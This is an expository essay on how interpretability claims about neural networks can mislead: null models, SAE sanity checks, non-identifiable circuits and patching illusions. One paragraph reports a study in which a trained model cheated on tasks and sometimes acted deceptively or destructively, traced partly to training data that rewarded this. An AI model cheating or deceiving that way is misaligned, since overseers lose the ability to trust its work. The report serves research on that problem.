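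Language models first learn which words tend to occur together and learn more grammar later. Saphra suggests (as she also told Quanta Magazine in 2025) that some structures from the early stages may survive after the network has stopped using them, like the human tailbone, and that others may be side effects of training. A researcher who finds such a structure in the finished network may build an explanation around something that does nothing.

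In one of Saphra's examples, words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammar tend to have similar activations. The model might represent grammatical structure, or words such as "football" and "match" might have similar activations merely because they often appear together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing because of how models learn during training. They learn links between nearby words first, and they learn long-distance links more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

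Another example comes from her own work, in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds. The trained models fell into clusters that handled new inputs differently. The team suspected that training runs got stuck in one cluster or another, but the runs in the worse cluster might just have been slower and would have caught up eventually. In that case, the most typical members of the worse cluster should have been drifting away from it. The team looked at earlier stages of training and found that the most typical members of each cluster instead became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other runs did move to the better one.

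Ablation is the obvious way to learn whether a network uses a part now, but Saphra objects that interventions can put a network into states it never met in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the part matters. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she groups interventions of this kind with explanations based on intuition alone, because both consider only a fully trained model on particular inputs. But she accepts that causal claims require interventions, and that even claims based on watching a network train may need experiments to confirm them.

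Training history is most useful for explaining why a structure exists, and less useful for establishing what it does. People can also fit a just-so story to a series of training snapshots as easily as to a single one. But unlike palaeontologists, machine learning researchers can rerun history. If they think a structure arose from some part of the training data, they can train another network without that part and see whether the structure still forms.

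Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows that looking at training is useful but difficult. The company took transcripts in which the model misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the original pre-trained model and the final one continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the pre-trained one, but was deceptive or destructive slightly less often. Anthropic couldn't trace these changes to particular latents, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, though, searching the training data for key phrases turned up examples that had rewarded the bad behaviour.

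Interest in this approach is growing. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott also argues for studying how models train and recommends a 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues that makes some of the same arguments.

### Giving explanations a chance to fail

The most direct remedy is to write down, before doing the experiment, a prediction that a rival explanation contradicts. Peng and colleagues did this when they predicted that a latent lost to absorption would return in a large enough SAE. Shi and colleagues ask for something similar at the highest of their six levels of claim. Researchers in medicine and psychology often *preregister* their predictions, meaning they record them publicly in advance. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before intervening. They also judged that their methods had revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they say they made that judgment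 without preregistering their hypotheses or making a blinded comparison.

Another remedy is to look for counterexamples. For the coffee latent, researchers can try "espresso" and "coffin", for which the rival labels imply different results. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every label on several datasets, which serves the same purpose when nobody has a particular rival in mind. Blinding also helps, because people who know which examples should show a pattern are more likely to see one. Bolukbasi and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both hid from their annotators which texts were controls. Researchers can also check whether a network with random weights would yield an equally good explanation.

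Readers can use reports of failures to judge how much selection lies behind the published successes. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of a one-quarter success rate is useful for this, although it depends on their own judgment of what was satisfying. A stricter estimate would require choosing the prompts at random, defining success beforehand and publishing every result.

Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability researchers take these steps. The studies described here suggest that researchers often take some of them but rarely preregister formally. One reason may be that finding an explanation has become much quicker than testing it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in an attribution graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within two hours, but checking it can take longer. Much of the testing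 can be automated, at least for labels. Tian and colleagues needed only one language model request per latent to produce ten new texts on which the latent's label could fail.

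## Comparing findings with a network that has nothing to find

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks blood oxygen in each as a sign of neural activity. The standard analysis tests every voxel separately for a change in signal when the photographs appear. In the salmon, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed this test, and some of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

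The team counted a voxel as active if *p* was below 0.001, so pure noise would pass less than once in a thousand tests. That is strict for a single test, but 8,064 tests on noise should produce about eight false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99.97%. Neighbouring voxels also have similar signals, partly because the analysis blurs the image, so false positives tend to occur side by side and look like an active region.

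The simplest remedy is a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it would lower a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.000006. Bennett's team used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive in the image, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Neither left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%. In a longer journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 67 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction.

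A test is demanding only if a false explanation would rarely pass it, and usually nobody knows how often one would. Scanning a dead salmon is a way to find out, because everybody already knows the right answer. Interpretability researchers can do the same by running their whole method on a *null model*, a comparison network or dictionary that they know lacks the structure they claim to find.

### Networks with random weights

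The usual null model has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports that the maps could still look plausible after the weights were randomised. A map's plausibility alone is therefore not evidence that it reflects what the network has learned.

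Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE, and tested how well the labels predicted which tokens activate the latents.

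The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model. They were further apart for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that researchers could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also checked that the labelling test could fail. They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, so that two occurrences of "dog" had nothing in common. The scores then fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks scored so well because they still process "dog" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on "dog", and a language model can easily label it.

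The latents' firing patterns support this explanation. In the random networks, latents in every layer tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. So the labels for the random networks were correct, but their scores didn't measure anything the networks had learned. A high average score for a trained network could also come from latents that fire on single tokens.

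### How many random copies to beat

Random networks differ from one another, so a single comparison could mislead. Méloux and colleagues propose making *B* random copies of the network, running the whole method on each, and calculating

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network}}{B+1}$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more copy, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1. With 20 copies, its chance of coming first is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a network that outscores all 20 just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy scores at least as high, *p* is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the network fails. With 100 copies, the trained network still passes if up to four score at least as high.

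The team applied this test to probes on the language model BERT. Some probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, using the average activation at each layer. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, although the later layers came closer. When other probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

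Testing many layers raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a *p* of about 0.0042 or lower, but the lowest *p* that 100 copies can give is about 0.0099. Meeting the threshold would take at least 239 copies. However, earlier work had also found that information about parts of speech peaks in the middle layers, so that result is unlikely to be luck.

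### Information that survives random weights

A probe can read sentiment from a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a random network turns "great" into (0.3, −0.8), "awful" into (0.9, 0.4) and "film" into (−0.5, 0.2). The average activation is (−0.1, −0.3) for "great film" and (0.2, 0.3) for "awful film". A probe with the weights −0.6 and −1.2 gives 0.42 for the first phrase and −0.48 for the second, so it separates them. The probe learned from labelled reviews which random numbers go with praise.

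The comparison with the salmon is misleading here because a random network's activations do hold information about the text. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so correcting for the number of tests removed the finding. The same correction wouldn't remove findings from a random network. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the tokens, and comparing BERT with a random network measures what training adds to it. Méloux and colleagues therefore don't conclude that most of BERT's layers lack this information.

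Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings in the random copies. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they contribute some geographic information, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

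Comparing with random weights is more informative when the property isn't easy to read from individual tokens. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on a network trained on lists of chess moves. The best SAEs trained on this network reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85 out of 1, while SAEs trained on a random network of the same design scored 0.01. A list of moves determines where the pieces are, but a network has to compute their positions from it. Even here, probes on a random network scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, because this depends heavily on how far the game has gone.

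### Artificial data with known features

Running the method on a random network shows what it finds when the network hasn't been trained, but not whether the SAE has found the right directions in a trained network, since nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths.

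They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, an angle of about 37° or less.

In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 43% of the features. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

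An SAE can copy activations fairly well with the wrong directions because 3,200 directions are very crowded in 100 dimensions, and many different combinations add up to nearly the same point. But the right directions could still be found. In the simpler version of the data, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features from the same data, even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance.

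How much a recovery rate of 7–9% matters depends on what the SAE is for. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Finding only the common features may therefore be enough to describe what a network usually does, but not to explain a rare behaviour.

The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, which real features presumably don't. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. This advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where the performance of SAEs with random parts was about as close to TopK's as to that of the other kinds.

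### SAEs with random parts

Those SAEs with random parts are the same team's second kind of check. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- *Fixed decoder*: every latent keeps the random direction it started with.
- *Nearly fixed decoder*: every latent's direction must stay within about 37° of its random start.
- *Fixed encoder*: the weights that determine when a latent fires stay random, apart from a threshold.

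If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, these versions should score much worse. But a language model given their latents' labels identified which passages activated the latents with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The other scores below are for BatchTopK.

| Test | Fully trained | Nearly fixed decoder | Fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
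| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a single latent at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test swaps latents between words. After a successful edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

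Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. Their conclusion is fair, but they overstate the results when they say the restricted versions "match" trained SAEs. Only the version with the nearly fixed decoder matches them on causal editing, and it does worse than the version with the fixed decoder at detecting concepts. Across two models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and 21 of 30 on detecting concepts.

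Shi and colleagues add that every restricted version still trained part of the SAE. This matters most for the labels, because they describe when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder trained freely in both versions that restricted the decoder, so their good labels aren't surprising. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

The nearly fixed decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests, because a latent can turn part of the way toward a feature. It can't end up pointing at the feature, since Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 37° of any given feature. But suppose a latent starts in a direction *r*, at right angles to a feature *f*. The direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* is still within the 37° limit, and its cosine similarity with *f* is 0.6. Two random directions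 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

When the team tightened the limit so that the similarity with such a feature could reach only about 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. When the directions could not move at all, it was about 0.55. Even a little learning about directions seems to improve the score considerably in this test, so the results do not show that random directions do just as well.

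### A harder test for random directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, devised a test on which it is harder for random directions to score well. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier researchers had traced the circuit that does this. Patching in activations from a prompt with a different name in place of "Mary" makes the model give that name instead. Makelov and colleagues measure how much of this effect they can reproduce by swapping only a few latents.

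For each prompt, they search for the best latents to exchange, without using the labels. They record how many latents they exchange and how much of the activation changes, because replacing nearly all of the activation is an easy way to control the output. If an SAE has a latent for "Mary", exchanging that latent should produce most of the change in the output. If its directions are random, the name will probably be spread over many latents.

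Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with a fixed random decoder do much worse on this test than trained SAEs, so the directions SAEs learn matter to at least one circuit. However, Makelov and colleagues got better control with directions computed from prompts labelled with the names and their order, so the SAE directions aren't the best available.

### What passing a null comparison shows

A null comparison tests only the part that the researchers made random.

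| What the researchers make random | What a better score for the original suggests |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights | Training the network contributed to the score |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The layers after the embeddings contributed |
| The SAE's directions | Learning the directions contributed |
| Which label goes with which input | The activations really are related to the labels |

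Without such comparisons, an explanation with no content can pass a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where scientists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables that predict their own future. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero. This description passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but it failed on all 129 when the researchers also required it to preserve some information about the original system.

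But rejecting every null model doesn't show that the remaining explanations are right. A latent that fires on "coffee" and "coffin" would beat a random direction whether researchers labelled it as coffee or as the letters "coff". When several explanations fit equally well, researchers face a separate problem, called *identifiability*, which null models don't solve.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures, in one case, how far passing null controls is from being sufficient. The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia models and labelled each latent with the next token it best predicted. They accepted a label if that token was more than four times as common as usual when the latent was active. They then ran the same test on random directions, scrambled latents, noisy copies of latents and latents that rarely fire, and the test rejected all 16 of these nulls.

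Next, they removed accepted latents one at a time and checked whether this hurt the model's prediction of the token in the label more than its predictions of other tokens. Of the 405 latents they could evaluate, 45% passed. For each one, they also tested other latents that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels, and only 0.5% of those passed. The labels therefore carried information about what the latents do, but more than half of the accepted latents tested lacked the specific effect the researchers were looking for.

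Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the removal test. To check, the team built directions that should affect particular tokens and removed those too. In the two layers from the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the accepted latents passed. In the larger model, removing the built directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is hard to interpret. The team also activated latents where they were normally inactive, and 65% had the expected effect. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests, so a latent that fails one may still do what its label describes.

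## When several explanations fit the same network

A latent that fires on "coffee" and "coffin" could stand for the drink or for a string of letters, and trying "espresso" would help to decide. Other questions stay open however often researchers repeat their tests. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you can't work out what they are, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. You need a different kind of fact, such as that they differ by 4. Statisticians call a question *identifiable* if the permitted evidence singles out one answer, up to harmless relabelling. ("7 and 3" and "3 and 7" count as the same answer.)

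*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why questions about neural networks often fail this standard. One is *underspecification*, where many models fit the observations. It mainly affects methods that read activations without changing them, such as probes and SAEs. With the codes for cats and dogs, for example, two different pairs of directions rebuilt every activation exactly. The other is *overdetermination*, where several parts are each enough to produce the behaviour. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the window would still have broken if only one had hit. Overdetermination mainly affects interventions. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that removing a part of a language model can leave its behaviour unchanged because other parts compensate, which they called the hydra effect.

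Researchers can reduce underspecification by accepting fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions.

### Two units and an OR gate

The same paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, that each copy the input. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one unit is 1, so the output always equals the input.

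If a researcher removes A by fixing it at 0, nothing changes, because B still carries the signal. Removing only B also changes nothing, because A still carries it. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both breaks the network.

Searching for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour raises a different problem, because A and B each reproduce it perfectly alone. Both circuits contain one unit, so neither is simpler. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other criterion that treats the two units alike can favour one over the other. A search program that stops at its first success will return one of them, and its user may never learn about the other.

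### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the explanations that fit a large network, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The team first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.5 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate. Some readings fail because each later neuron must compute its own gate from the gates before it. An average of about 536 complete readings per circuit remained,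 or 45,543 in all.

The team also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first input without the second, or the second without the first". For each of two algorithms, the team searched for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

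These explanations had passed the field's usual tests. The circuits reproduced the output without error, the gates fitted together, and the algorithms' steps responded correctly to every intervention. Preferring sparser circuits still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even counting only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

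The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But the two algorithms for XOR do involve different intermediate computations. A fairer objection is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to test an explanation. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. More demanding tasks may therefore leave fewer explanations, but not necessarily just one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

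Later work suggests that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task. A network with only 40 connections has about a trillion possible circuits, so many will produce nearly the same total by coincidence. Small differences between the totals don't matter if the model prefers its answer by a clear margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons like those researchers report as explanations, from three families of language models, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers can therefore measure how common alternative circuits are in each case.

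### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

The interventions in the XOR search come from the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines when a network counts as implementing a simple causal model. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. This is stricter than requiring matching outputs, because it also tests the intermediate steps.

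Suppose a network looks at four letters and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does, and it answers "yes" if the two variables agree. To test the first variable, researchers use an *interchange intervention*:

1. They choose a *base* input, AABB, and a *source* input, ACDE. Both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source, so the correct answer to each is "yes".
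2. They run the algorithm on the base, but give the first variable its value from the source. The variables now disagree, so the algorithm answers "no".
3. They run the network on the source and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds the first variable.
4. They run the network on the base, swap in the recorded part and let the network finish. If the explanation is right, it also answers "no".

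Neither input gives "no" by itself, so the network can't pass by repeating its answer to one of them. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of answers that match the algorithm's is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

When a variable doesn't correspond to particular neurons, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. A popular method by Geiger and colleagues, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because the map is trained to pass the test, passing is weaker evidence when the map has more freedom.

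### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if there are no restrictions on how an algorithm is aligned with a network, because any algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can, and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.

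Under these mild assumptions, a map can match the algorithm by doing the computation itself. The activation identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do. It can then send the network to an activation that gives the required answer, since every answer has at least one. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but experiments found the same problem in networks that don't. The experiments used the task from the earlier example of Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, this algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had never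 learned the task.

The result revives an old argument in the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. The usual illustration is a rock. Suppose a machine alternates between states 1 and 2. A rock is always changing slightly, so we can label its condition at four successive moments *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If we define state 1 as "*a* or *c*" and state 2 as "*b* or *d*", the rock goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, just as the machine does.

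David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a machine's rules also cover what *would* happen in states and with inputs that never occurred, whereas Putnam's definitions describe only what the rock happened to do. Chalmers also required each variable of a complex machine to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, which makes accidental matches much harder to find.

Interchange interventions seem to be what Chalmers asked for, since they test what the network would do if a variable had a different value. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers had presumed that causal and counterfactual conditions would block arguments like Putnam's. The new theorem shows that these conditions aren't enough if we place no limits on how we translate between network and algorithm. Putnam's match between system and algorithm comes entirely from how the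 states are defined, and the random language model's comes mostly from an eight-layer map trained to give the right answers.

### What could justify a simpler map?

The obvious defence is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations of the activation space. A rotation can't do much computing, so if a network passes under one, more of the match is due to the network itself. Rotations also suit networks because each step takes weighted sums of an activation's entries.

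The evidence partly supports this defence. While a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was learning the task with the names, accuracy under linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Under the eight-layer map, accuracy was nearly perfect from the start, even before any training. The linear map therefore seems to have measured something about the model. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of it.

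Restricting the map in this way assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly. A linear search will miss any variables they represent non-linearly. Researchers also can't use the search to show that representations are linear, because they have already assumed it. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and suggest deciding case by case whether the assumption is reasonable.

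Testing the map on new inputs requires no such assumption. When the team trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, as a look-up table's would be. But non-linear maps did well on new inputs that resembled the old ones, so the test inputs have to differ in a way that matters. Random-weight controls also help, since a map that succeeds on an untrained network can't reflect anything the network learned.

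### The patching illusion

Even a single direction can pass the test for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies a number, *x*. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so the third seems to produce the entire output.

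Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| What we patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit, even though patching either of its two units alone has no effect. The direction captures the difference between 1 and 5 in the first unit, and the patch writes half of that difference into the second unit, which the output then doubles. The patch thus opens a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

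Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model keeps track of which name came first in order to name Mary, not John, as the person who receives something. Earlier work had found that the feedforward step in layer 8 contributes little to this tracking. The team used DAS to look for the information there anyway, and in the residual stream just after that layer, which the information has to pass through. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, on average. A value above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name.

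| What they patched | Feedforward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later steps can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feedforward step, removing the part of the direction that doesn't reach later steps eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The feedforward step leaves plenty of room for such illusions because it computes 3,072 numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. The team even found effective directions after replacing the step's weights with random ones.

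The illusion can also mislead people who edit the facts a model has learned. Researchers can change a small part of one layer's weights so that the model outputs Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, because such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers these edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and that they can work by activating a dormant pathway.

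### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them had developed. The patch to GPT-2's feedforward step changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, whereas they often see accuracies of around 85% in their own studies. They think this weak effect shows only that DAS failed to find anything in that step. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

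Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that later steps can't read and checks whether the effect survives. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is faithful. The output then rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a good explanation fails the test. This happens only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, the output is 5, but the supposedly illusory direction then gives 5 too. Either way, the test can't tell the two directions apart in the toy network, whose output reads only one direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the direction in the residual stream passed and the one in the feedforward step didn't.

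Their deepest objection is that the toy network copies its input in more than one way. We can describe the first two units by their sum and difference, scaled to length 1. Both directions carry a copy of *x* and contribute *x* and −*x* to the output. The third unit adds another *x*, so the output is *x* − *x* + *x*. On this description, the "illusory" direction is a working part of the network, but another part normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network in this way makes the direction look meaningful. The network's weights and activations fit both descriptions, so we can't identify from them whether the direction is illusory.

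For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues give reasons to prefer the description without cancelling parts. Directions like this should exist in nearly every feedforward step that lies between two components passing a signal, and it would be surprising if all those steps took part in the task and cancelled themselves out. Random weights also produce such directions, which is further evidence that training didn't put them there. These are good reasons, but they are judgments of plausibility. They also assume that attention and feedforward steps are meaningful units, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge.

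*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that doesn't need a dormant direction. The paper's thought experiment adds a neuron to a normal language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A direction halfway between this one and the gender neuron's can link the two, so that patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" changes "is" to "are". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs agree with gender.

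Real models have no such added neuron, but they have many directions that separate inputs by properties a task doesn't depend on. *Parasite Features* reports finding such false features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes false matches harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

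### Declaring the question

Pragmatists may accept several explanations of the same network if each one lets them predict and control it well, and use whichever is most convenient. Méloux and colleagues compare this with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists know that those formulations agree in general, though, whereas explanations of a neural network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that researchers have tested.

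*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This matters when a company files a circuit with a regulator as evidence about its model, because another competent analyst could have filed one that behaves differently.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers declare three things:

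- the *queries*, which are the questions about the network that an explanation should answer, such as what it outputs if we set unit A to 1;
- the *permitted explanations*, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
- the *error measure*, which scores how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

The error of an explanation *e* is then its average over the queries *q*:

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\big]$$

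The question is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error. Otherwise, researchers should report every explanation that ties for the lowest. For the OR gate, suppose the only query is what the network outputs for each input. The four possible circuits are neither unit, A alone, B alone, and both. The last three have zero error, so the correct report is that either unit is enough, and naming only A would be misleading.

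The proposal suits pragmatists because it lets them choose the question. But once they have chosen it, the network determines which explanations fit best. Many existing scores have this form. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus the error on a particular set of queries.

A declared question can still be a bad one. A researcher could permit only a short list of explanations so that a favourite wins, but readers would then see that its uniqueness was an assumption. The full set of explanations may also be too large to be useful, as with the 45,543 readings of the XOR network. Researchers could then report what all the explanations share and where they differ.

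### Can better interventions settle it?

Realists can accept all of this and answer that researchers should use harder queries. Adding queries can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and it may shrink the set to one. For the OR gate, two more queries are enough. In each, we set the input to 0, force one unit to 1 and leave the other alone.

| | Output if we force A to 1 | Output if we force B to 1 |
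|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with A alone treats B as permanently 0, so it wrongly predicts that forcing B to 1 has no effect. Only the circuit with both units passes the test. The smaller circuits were enough to produce the behaviour but were incomplete accounts of the network.

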